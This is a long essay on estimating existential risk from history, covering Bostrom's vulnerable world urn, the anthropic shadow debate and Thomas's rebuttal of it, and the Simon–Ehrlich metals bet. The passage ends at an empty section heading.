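Early nuclear tests show what people can and can't learn from a smaller error. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. Then in 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test named Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, or at most 8. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people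 on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calls it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Scientists could correct their treatment of lithium after 1954, but nobody would have been left to correct a mistake about the atmosphere. Castle Bravo is also relevant to the atmospheric calculation because it showed that expert calculations of new physical effects can be badly wrong, even when they come with a margin of error.

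In *Trial Without Error*, a letter about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) objected to demands for proof that a technology is safe before it is used, arguing that there is no learning without error. The first models of a machine are seldom reliable, and people discover the faults by using them. The steam engine would never have met such a demand. Fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected, and doing nothing new also has risks.

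Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, preventing harm beforehand, with resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. He wanted a balance between them, and would have guarded in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous harms. In energy policy he favoured variety, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the industry. This is sensible advice for keeping failures recoverable, because a country with several power sources can lose one and rely on the others.

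But resilience requires survivors, and Wildavsky seems to have recognised this. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that if the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In his later book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. He would probably disagree with Bostrom about how many dangers would leave people unable to recover, and how much safety people lose by guarding against ones that wouldn't.

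### The urn of inventions

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. So far the results have been overwhelmingly good and nobody has drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

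Bostrom's example of a black ball is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could make one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government ban on nuclear physics would make people wonder about the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. The authorities could not confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries either. Millions of people would be able to build a bomb, and a few of them would use one, destroying many cities.

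Other inventions could destroy civilization through the actions of sane people. A weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever country struck first, or millions of people might each have good reasons to do something slightly harmful that together caused a disaster.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

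Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. This threshold is far below extinction. The Black Death killed a larger share of Europeans than that, and Europe recovered, so the formal hypothesis could be true even if the world could recover from every such disaster. Bostrom also describes a stricter version limited to existential catastrophes, which is the relevant version for an absorbing state, one that cannot be left once entered.

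The chance of drawing a black ball from the urn is not constant, because inventions are not independent. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that the danger of a technology depends on what else exists. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. Earlier inventions can also make a later one more dangerous. The bomb in Bostrom's story is so deadly because glass, metal and batteries are already widely available.

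Bostrom accepts much of this. He says a vulnerability opens when people discover a dangerous technology and closes if they acquire an affordable defence. He also recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which would make little sense if the order in which they arrived didn't matter. Ingenuity can still help, provided that the defence is widely available before somebody uses the dangerous technology to cause harm.

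People don't make discoveries at random. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, considers the argument that if some form of matter could easily destroy the world, nature would have produced it by chance long ago. He replies that nature has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the physics can search in the right place.

Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and once somebody learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, a fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If the example works, though,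 the planet's long history without fires would be almost no evidence of its safety, because the danger begins when the inhabitants learn how to start one.

Bostrom's claim that we have been lucky so far is harder to defend than his urn metaphor. He makes a good case that policy would not have saved anyone if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. But how hard they are to make is fixed by physics. If the urn contains no black balls, people needed no luck to avoid drawing one. The record of safe draws fits an urn without black balls at least as well as an urn with some, so calling that record lucky partly assumes that the urn contains black balls, which is what the metaphor is supposed to make plausible.

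Care also helped avert disasters in the history Bostrom himself recounts. He says only nine states have nuclear weapons partly because of treaties and other efforts to stop the spread of the weapons, and Oppenheimer ordered the calculations about the atmosphere before anyone tested a bomb.

The "Friendly World Hypothesis", Nielsen's name for the rough opposite of Bostrom's view, is that people are extremely unlikely to develop capabilities that make their own extinction nearly inevitable. Nielsen doubts that any ordinary test could decide between the two views, because they concern every technology people might ever develop. Even an invention that killed everyone would not prove that such an invention had been nearly inevitable. He still takes the danger seriously, because fire and nuclear weapons would have seemed implausible to people who did not yet know how they worked.

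### When caution adds to the risk

One response to the urn is to stop drawing from it. Bostrom rejects this as a general policy because people everywhere would have to give up nearly all invention. He thinks the resulting "permanent stagnation" would itself be an existential catastrophe. Deutsch also considers stagnation a risk, since a society that stops creating knowledge has to face new dangers with only what it already knows.

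Refusing every avoidable risk of ruin can lower a society's chance of long-term survival. Suppose a society has a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century. A new technology would permanently reduce this to 0.1 per cent, but introducing it carries a one-off 5 per cent risk of extinction. Refusing the technology is safer for the first five centuries. By the end of the sixth, however, a society that introduced it is more likely to have survived, and after 100 centuries its chance of survival is 86 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a society that refused.

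The example depends on people taking the 5 per cent risk only once. If the protection soon became obsolete and they had to take a similar risk with each new technology, their chance of surviving twenty such risks would be only about 36 per cent. Wildavsky and Deutsch are right that caution can keep people from gaining protective knowledge, but whether that makes caution a mistake depends on how much lasting protection the knowledge would provide.

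### Whether the danger will pass

Many people who think the risk is high today expect it to fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself and either learns to control that power or perishes. Even on this view, the chance of survival depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the chance of getting through two centuries is 64 per cent, but it falls to 11 per cent for ten centuries and about 1 in 70,000 for fifty.

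In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad questions why the risk should fall at all. People who consider it high usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will probably be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that their accounts lack detail. Greater international unity, for instance, would give governments more people to protect. But even a world government would have only twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, and Thorstad thinks this change would reduce the risk by far less than is required.

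He takes more seriously an economic model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In this model, the risk of catastrophe rises with consumption and falls with the output of a separate safety sector:

risk = constant × (consumption)^ε × (safety)^−β

The exponents ε and β set how strongly each affects the risk. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they move workers and research into safety. Under suitable conditions, the risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero, fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Simon's theory lacks this kind of mechanism for dangers without a market price.

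Thorstad's main objection is that most people who worry about the largest risks think they come from technology, not consumption. Spending on safety may also create new dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it.

The model's favourable result also depends on society dividing its resources in the best possible way. In practice, each country would rather let others pay for protection that benefits everyone, and politicians facing an election have little reason to spend money on dangers that may be centuries away. These objections don't show that the risk will stay high, but they mean that growing wealth alone is not enough reason to expect it to fall. People would have to spend much more of that wealth on safety, and those most worried about extinction think such work has so far received far too little money.

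## Whether survivors are bound to underestimate the danger

The calculations so far have counted 81 years without nuclear war as 81 years of evidence. But anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was, because extinction would have left nobody to look. Some researchers conclude that the record makes the world look safer than it is, and have calculated by how much. Their arithmetic is correct, but forecasters need to answer a different question.

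### The catastrophes nobody could find

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) considers natural disasters that might end human life, such as a supervolcano eruption. Scientists usually estimate how often these happen from the traces of past ones. But any planet with scientists on it must have escaped every disaster that would have prevented them from existing. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that no one could observe because they would have left no observers.

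The simplest model in the paper has one possible disaster in some stretch of the past. P is the probability that the disaster happens, and Q is the probability that humanity survives if it does. People can be alive afterwards in two ways: the disaster did not happen, which has probability 1 − P, or it happened and they survived it, which has probability PQ. Among the histories that leave survivors, the share that includes the disaster is therefore

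PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is smaller than P, because the disaster eliminates some of the histories in which it occurs. Ćirković and colleagues divide P by this share to get what they call the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

In the paper's example, an eruption as large as that of Toba, in Indonesia, has an even chance of happening in a million years (P = 0.5), and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Out of 100 such histories, we would expect 50 with no eruption, 5 with an eruption that people survive, and 45 that end in extinction. Of the 55 histories with survivors, 5 include an eruption, or 1 in 11. The true probability is 1 in 2, so the paper concludes that the danger is 5.5 times what people would estimate from the past.

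The parameter grows without limit as Q, the chance of surviving, approaches zero. If an eruption always killed everyone, nobody alive would find one in their past, whether its chance was one in two or one in a billion. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say that people "should have no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. If they are right, the argument from past success fails for the dangers that matter most.

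The paper limits this bias to dangers that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, that remain quite uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Supervolcanoes fit this description well. Asteroids fit it less well, because astronomers can look for them with telescopes, including 100-kilometre objects whose impact in the last million years would have left nobody to find the crater. Astronomers can also estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know about the Sun's neighbourhood in the galaxy. Neither kind of evidence depends on whether Earth has been lucky.

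### Bounds designed to avoid the bias

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already looked for evidence that was not distorted by the luck of having survived. They considered events that would destroy or permanently sterilise a planet, including a few that people feared a particle accelerator might set off. They argued that nearly four billion years of life on Earth does not rule out even a universe in which such an event typically sterilises each region every 10,000 years, since any observers would be living in one of the regions that happened to escape.

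They first considered objects whose destruction would not have killed anyone on Earth. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years. This kind of check fails only for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Nobody could see it happen elsewhere, because the light and the destruction would arrive together.

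Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation to estimate how often vacuum decay occurs. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them. But Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated that the average interval between catastrophes is more than 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and more than 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent confidence.

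The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found a mistake in the general form of this argument. His *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) explains that an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. A planet that formed late then has the same chance of lasting another five billion years as one that formed early, so Earth's late formation is no evidence about how often asteroids destroy planets. The argument works only for a catastrophe that would also have stopped Earth from forming. Vacuum decay is such a catastrophe, and the bound was most needed there, so it may still hold where it matters most.

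Kent also disputed Tegmark and Bostrom's limit on the risk from accelerators. They had taken natural collisions to be at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to trigger a disaster, which put the annual risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion. Kent replied that on the most cautious assumptions the factor was only ten. He also doubted that one in a trillion was reassuringly small, because the loss would include every future generation.

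Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) studied the risk of human extinction from natural causes in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be about one in ten at an extinction rate of one in 87,000 a year, and about one in a million at a rate of one in 14,000 a year. So they consider the rate almost certain to be below one in 14,000 and likely to be below one in 87,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate is likely to be below one in 870,000.

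They then tested whether an anthropic shadow could undermine these upper limits. They supposed that early humans had to take some further step, such as acquiring language or science, before they could study their own past. If that step happens by chance at a steady rate, the bias is small however slow the rate. In a world where humans usually die out within 1,000 years, the few who develop science must do so unusually fast, so they would look back on roughly 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000. Even if the step would take billions of years on average, the upper limits less than double.

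The bias becomes severe only if science always takes almost the same time to develop. If it always took exactly 200,000 years, everyone able to ask the question would have at least that much history behind them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible. The timing of earlier advances evidently varied a great deal. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

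They also checked their bounds against other mammals, whose extinctions mostly would not have stopped humans from evolving. The highest estimate they cite for a typical mammal species' extinction risk is about one in 560,000 a year, well below the bounds derived from 200,000 years of human survival. If humans had survived only by extraordinary luck, one might expect natural dangers to have wiped out these other species more often.

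### A coin and a dog

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that nobody needs to correct for the shadow. He says people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence.

He uses a model much like that of Ćirković and colleagues. Each generation on Earth consists of one person. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to a late generation. He knows Q and wants to estimate P, so he works out from the rocks how often eruptions have happened. Life survived them all. Should he take the observed frequency as his estimate, or raise it to allow for possible histories in which nobody survived to examine the rocks?

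Thomas begins with a coin. Jacob doesn't know how biased it is, so he tosses it n times and gets k heads. If the chance of heads is P, the probability of this result is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k)

which is highest when P equals k/n, the observed frequency. The more often Jacob tosses the coin, the more strongly the evidence favours values close to that frequency.

Now Thomas adds a dog called Gemma, who barks with probability 1 − Q each time the coin lands heads. This time she never barks. Given k heads, the probability of her silence is Q^k, which doesn't depend on P. So once Jacob has counted the heads, Gemma's silence gives him no further information about the coin, and he should keep the observed frequency as his estimate. Replacing heads with eruptions and barks with extinctions gives the probabilities in Jack's problem.

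Toby Crisford's earlier online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes the same point with the example of a planet where each catastrophe may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. Yet they should ignore the sky's color and estimate the rate from the number of catastrophes they have had.

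Even the 2010 paper supports this, in a more general model that it sets out after the single-eruption example. There are N occasions on which a disaster might happen, each with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β. The probability that observers exist and have k disasters in their past is proportional to

α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

The part of this that includes α is the formula for Jacob's coin. With the uniform prior that Ćirković and colleagues assume, the most probable value of α is therefore k/N, the frequency in the record, however lethal the disasters are.

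### Why 1 in 11 does not imply 1 in 2

Survivors find eruptions in 1 period out of 11 when P is 1/2, yet they should infer that P is near 1/11 when that is what they find. These claims are compatible because predicting the record from a known danger is different from estimating an unknown danger from the record.

Suppose that Jack's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, that Q is 0.1 as before, and that P is either 1/2 or 1/11.

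| What Jack learns | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Value of P it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues found. Survivors would expect to see one eruption in 11 periods if P were 1/2, but only about one in 101 if P were 1/11. So once Jack takes his survival as given, finding an eruption should make him think that P is higher.

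But Jack shouldn't take his survival for granted. If P were 1/2, life would have had only about one chance in 700 of lasting 11 periods, so his survival is strong evidence against that value. It outweighs the evidence from the eruption, and together they favour 1/11 by 72 to 1. A single head in 11 tosses favours a 1/11 chance of heads over a fair coin by the same ratio, so the adjustments for lethal eruptions cancel exactly.

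Thomas compares the mistake to misreading a medical test. A negative result may be strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but if the disease was very likely beforehand, the patient may well still have it. Similarly, Jack's single eruption is evidence for a high value of P, but his survival had already made high values very unlikely.

The extreme case, in which every eruption is fatal, works the same way. Jack finds no eruptions, so the observed frequency is zero, and the true chance is probably a little higher. The same would be true of heads for a coin that had landed tails 1,000 times in a row, but that run would still give us some confidence that heads is rare.

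Thomas also applies this analysis to the other two papers. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues adjust for the shadow, they take as given that humans survived long enough to become scientific observers, and ask what else humanity's long history shows. But surviving that long is evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes this evidence, the adjustment disappears and the original bounds stand, even in the model where science takes a fixed 200,000 years.

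Thomas starts from the fact that no vacuum decay has happened here in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. This gives an average interval of at least 4.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, compared with the 2.5 billion that Tegmark and Bostrom obtained. In trying to avoid a bias, Tegmark and Bostrom discarded good evidence and made the universe look more dangerous than the data suggest.

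### The observer on Mars

Gemma's barking doesn't affect whether Jacob exists, whereas a fatal eruption would have prevented Jack from existing. A defender of the shadow could say that this difference is what matters. Thomas therefore introduces Jill, who belongs to Jack's generation but lives on Mars, where nothing threatens extinction. She knows all about Earth's history, so if an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, she could have found out.

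Jack and Jill can share almost all their evidence. Both know the value of Q, the number of eruptions, and that Jack and Jill exist. The main difference is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". If Jack should think eruptions are more frequent than Jill does, it must be because of this difference, and Thomas doesn't see how that difference would be relevant to volcanoes.

Self-locating evidence is knowledge of who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world contains. It can sometimes affect what people should believe about the world. Suppose there are either 10 people or 100, and someone has no idea which of them they are. Their chance of being any particular person is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one. Learning which person they are therefore favours the small world by 10 to 1.

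This complicates Jill's case, because eruptions affect how many people ever live. Suppose she doesn't yet know who she is, and sets her probability of an eruption equal to its known chance. When she learns that she is Jill, she should give more weight to worlds with fewer people, and so to fatal eruptions. Her probability would then no longer match the known chance.

Thomas's solution is that people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, when they already know who they are. He expects this to be controversial, but argues that otherwise nobody could say how likely a coin was to land heads without first working out whether the toss would affect how many people ever live. That seems a good reason to accept his principle, although someone with a different theory of self-locating evidence could reject it.

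The main rival theories don't support the anthropic shadow either. The self-sampling assumption tells people to reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers. The self-indication assumption gives extra weight to possible worlds with more observers. Trammell, a commenter in an online discussion of Thomas's paper opened by Eli Rose (2024), compared the two using a world that lasts at most two periods. The risk of destruction after the first period is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two are equally likely. On both assumptions, an observer in the second period should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 per cent to 36 per cent, which is also the ordinary Bayesian answer.

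Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that the theories disagree if there are two such planets. The probability of the higher risk is then still 36 per cent under self-indication, but 39 per cent under self-sampling. Both figures are below the 50 per cent that someone who learned nothing from surviving would have kept. Trammell attributed the gap between the two theories to the doomsday argument, which is that people are more likely to find themselves this early in human history if that history will be short.

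Crisford found that two assumptions would restore the full shadow. There must be a great many inhabited planets, and the reference class must include only observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Some planet would then have survivors at this stage however great the danger, so their existence would be no evidence about it. But it is hard to say which stage of life on another planet is the same as ours, and a different reference class gives a different answer. As Crisford notes, Bostrom himself argued in his book *Anthropic Bias* that such conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of reference class, and the anthropic shadow seems to depend on it too much.

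Ignoring the evidence of one's own survival can also lead to terrible decisions. *Against Anthropic Shadow* gives the example of someone playing Russian roulette with one of two guns, chosen at random. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. The player survives the first round and must play again with either gun. If survival were no evidence of which gun the player had used, the choice wouldn't matter. But people who keep the same gun have about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while people who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. Jonas Moss, who had defended the anthropic shadow in the comments, largely conceded after considering this case.

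Will Howard raised a subtler version of the objection in the discussion Rose opened. In his example, a player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and dies on drawing a red one. After many rounds, the player must either draw again or accept a fixed 10 per cent chance of death. Players who treat survival as evidence will always draw again, since they have seen only safe balls. Howard thought that a rule that led to the same choice for every jar must be irrational, but he withdrew the objection after simulating the game. For instance, if half the jars have a 20 per cent chance of a red ball and half have a 1 per cent chance, about 99 of every 100 players who survive twenty rounds have one of the safer jars.

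The doomsday argument is more pessimistic, and disproving the anthropic shadow does not refute it, because it relies on the number of people born so far rather than on eruptions missing from the record. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a version of the argument and concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2 per cent, which would come to at least 18 per cent over a century if it stayed that high. The paper also allows that a falling birth rate could satisfy the argument without any catastrophe.

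Philosophers still disagree about the underlying question. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but argues that this does not explain why life exists. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, objects to treating observers differently from any other physical pattern unless observers are metaphysically special. Both positions fit Thomas's view better than they fit the anthropic shadow. Even so, the blogger Karlin was still applying that older idea to geopolitics in 2025.

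### When survivors do mislead

Survivorship bias is a real error in many other settings. In one of Thomas's examples, David finds ten people who have reached 100 on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence that the diet is good for the heart, because David chose people who were alive at 100, and he could probably have found ten even if the diet were quite unhealthy.

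Suppose instead that David had chosen ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100. If the diet raised each person's chance of reaching 100 from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10, this result would be almost ten million times as likely as if the diet did nothing. David has ten centenarians in both studies, but in the second, anyone who died early would have stayed in the sample and counted against the diet.

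A useful test is therefore whether the researcher would probably have got the same sample if the danger had been much greater. David probably would have when he looked for centenarians, but not when he followed people from youth.

Humanity's own record does not fit either version exactly. An astronomer who searched the galaxy for inhabited planets and then looked for fatal eruptions in their past would be making David's mistake. An astronomer who had picked Earth at random billions of years ago and watched it ever since could treat its survival as good evidence. People on Earth did neither, which is why Thomas needs his argument about Jack and Jill. If that argument is right, Earth's survival is much the same kind of evidence for us as it would be for the second astronomer.

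Simon's appeal to humanity's survival is therefore somewhat better evidence than it first appeared, since long survival would be improbable if people regularly ruined themselves. But his wider list of successes can still suffer from ordinary survivorship bias, because someone who looks only for averted disasters will find plenty, whatever the usual rate of success.

### Doomsday predictions that failed

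People have often predicted the end of the world and have so far been wrong. Ryan Briggs, a critic of recent warnings, offered this as a reason to doubt them. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job," because only people in a surviving world can count the failed predictions.

According to Thomas's analysis, survivors are not bound to underestimate the danger. Suppose preachers had made twenty separate predictions that the world would end, each with an even chance of being right. The world would have had about one chance in a million of surviving them all. If instead the preachers had no special insight and the world was in little danger, its survival was almost certain. The failed predictions are therefore evidence against the preachers by about a million to one.

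Crisford argued along these lines in the comments on the post. He imagined tossing a biased coin hundreds of times and sometimes painting a blue tile red when the coin landed heads. People whose tile stays blue will have seen fewer heads than average, but they should still estimate the bias by counting heads. The post's author replied that people can see a tile of either colour, while nobody can observe their own extinction. Thomas's Martian example is a response to this objection. Jill could have observed the extinction of life on Earth, and it is hard to see why Jack should draw a different conclusion from the same history.

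Still, the failures are much weaker evidence against a modest claim, such as that each prediction had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If that were so, the world would have had a 98 per cent chance of outlasting all twenty. It also matters who made the predictions and why. The post mentions the possible reply that scientists and philosophers may be better than pastors at foreseeing the end of the world. Anyone who accepts that reply needs to show that the newer forecasts rest on better evidence, and can't dismiss the old failures by pointing out that we survived them.

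### Short records and new dangers

If Thomas is right, critics can no longer claim that survivors are bound to underestimate the danger, but they can still object that a short record proves little. By the rule of three, 200,000 years of survival put the upper limit on the annual rate of natural extinction at about 1 in 67,000, compared with 1 in 27 for nuclear war. The limits differ so much only because the first record is about 2,500 times as long.

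People also cannot apply the long record to new dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their bounds cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. If modern life has made an old danger worse, people can still use the bounds to work out how much worse it would have to be to reach a given level of risk. For natural diseases to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, modern conditions must have made them at least 14 times as dangerous as before on the most cautious bound, and 870 times on the most optimistic. Travel between continents may have increased the danger by that much, but anyone who claims the risk is that high has to give some reason to think it has.

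In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) defends the anthropic shadow and draws a more alarming conclusion from it, that Earth may have escaped some catastrophe that is long overdue. A small human action could now trigger it, as a pin bursts an overinflated balloon. Turchin worries most that greenhouse gases could push the climate past an unknown tipping point into a state too hot for people to survive.

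In a simplified example, Turchin supposes that Earth has a 50 per cent chance of being sterilised in any 100 million years. Its chance of surviving for 4.5 billion years would then be about one in 35 trillion. Even at that level of risk, people could expect tens of millions of years before a natural catastrophe sterilised the planet, which is why Turchin worries mainly about what humans might trigger.

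Thomas's analysis removes most of the reason to believe in such extreme luck. If our history had only one chance in 35 trillion of happening under high danger, it is overwhelming evidence that the danger was lower, unless there are very strong independent reasons to think it was high. But Turchin's worry about new human actions does not depend on the anthropic shadow. If people raise carbon dioxide faster than natural processes ever did, Earth's long survival is weaker evidence that this is safe, because Earth has never been through such a change.

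The record also gives no direct information about how deadly an unprecedented kind of disaster would be. In the general model of Ćirković and colleagues, the factor for lethality is (1 − β)^k, where β is the lethality of each disaster and k is the number survived. Surviving one eruption is nine times as likely if the chance of survival is 90 per cent as it is if the chance is 10 per cent. But when k is zero, the factor equals 1 for every value of β, so the record does not favour any value over another.

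Humans lived through the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, so there is some evidence about whether they can survive huge eruptions. Some researchers think Toba reduced the human population to about 1,000. Others doubt this, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that people in South Africa thrived before and after it. Most other great apes also seem to have avoided a population collapse at the time, which makes it less likely that humans survived only by extraordinary luck. There is no such evidence for a war in which both sides use nuclear weapons, so any estimate of whether humanity would survive one has to be based on the likely effects on climate, food and society.

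## Disasters that were averted: metals, food, ozone and computers

Since nobody has lived through an irreversible catastrophe, optimists usually cite other dangers that humanity came through: shortages of metal and food, damage to the ozone layer, and the computer fault that many people feared on 1 January 2000. How much these cases prove depends on whether the danger was real, whether people could see it coming, whether they had smaller failures to learn from, and how much their skill helped them escape.

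### The bet on five metals

In 1980 Julian Simon challenged Paul Ehrlich to pick any raw materials he expected to grow scarcer. Ehrlich and two fellow scientists, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. They signed a contract for an imaginary basket holding $200 worth of each. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price rose over ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it fell, they would pay him.

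In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The metals' real price had fallen by 36 per cent, according to HumanProgress, a website that collects evidence of rising living standards. Nearly all of the fall came from adjusting for inflation. By 1990 it took about $1,600 to buy what $1,000 had bought in 1980, while the metals still cost roughly $1,000.

Simon may have been lucky with the decade of his bet. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) used American price records from 1900 to 2008 to repeat the bet for every ten-year period. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent, and 59.5 per cent of bets lasting 25 years. The decade that began in 1980 was one of the 15 worst for him.

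Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy redid the calculation for HumanProgress with data up to 2019, but measured prices in hours of work, dividing the cost of the basket by an American blue-collar worker's hourly earnings. On this measure Simon would have won 54.2 per cent of the ten-year bets. The original contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on the closing date. When Pooley and Tupy removed every bet that would have ended in a war year, Simon would have won 69.9 per cent of the remaining 73.

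Much of the disagreement depends on whether metal prices are compared with wages or with other prices. Between 1900 and 2019, the dollar price of the five metals rose about thirtyfold, and American consumer prices rose by about as much, so the metals were roughly as expensive relative to other goods at the end as at the start. But hourly pay rose more than 230-fold, so an hour's work bought nearly eight times as much metal. Most of that improvement came from workers becoming more productive in general, rather than from any particular success with copper or tin. Inflation-adjusted prices, which the contract specified, are the better measure of whether metals became scarcer relative to other goods. Hours of work are more relevant to Simon's wider claim that people become better off even as they use more resources.

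The design of the basket also favoured Ehrlich, because a price can rise by any amount but cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. If one metal tripled in price and the other four each lost a quarter of their value, the basket would gain 20 per cent, and Ehrlich would win even though four of his five metals had become cheaper. The average gain has a similar bias. If a metal doubles in price in one decade and halves in the next, it returns to its original price, but the average of the two changes is a gain of 25 per cent. So Ehrlich could win most of the bets even if the metals became no dearer in the long run.

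In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski (2022) analysed the bet as a short sale, in which someone sells a borrowed asset and hopes to buy it back for less. Simon was in effect the seller. They considered what each man could have known in 1980 and concluded that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he chose the metals and amounts carefully.

Removing the war years is harder to defend. Simon would have won only about nine of the 37 excluded bets, probably in part because wars increase the demand for metal. A test of whether ingenuity keeps up with demand needs to include the years when demand was especially high. Pooley and Tupy also counted the War on Terror as a war, which removes years from the commodity boom after 2000. The decade ending in 2008 was Ehrlich's best in all the data that Kiel and colleagues examined.

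All these percentages are less precise than they look, because the bets overlap. A bet from 1980 to 1990 shares nine of its ten years with a bet from 1981 to 1991, and a century of prices contains only ten separate decades. An earlier count by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues cite, used the separate decades of the twentieth century, and Simon won five of the ten. One such bet is therefore weak evidence for either man's theory.

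The long history of prices supports Simon better than the bet does. Between 1900 and 2019 the world gained six billion people, who used far more metal than their ancestors, yet the five metals did not become more expensive relative to other goods. But these were easy conditions for human ingenuity. A shortage of tin develops over years, every buyer can see the price rise, and people who can't afford tin cans can use aluminium ones. Even if ingenuity had failed, people would mostly have just paid more for metal.

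### The bets that Simon refused

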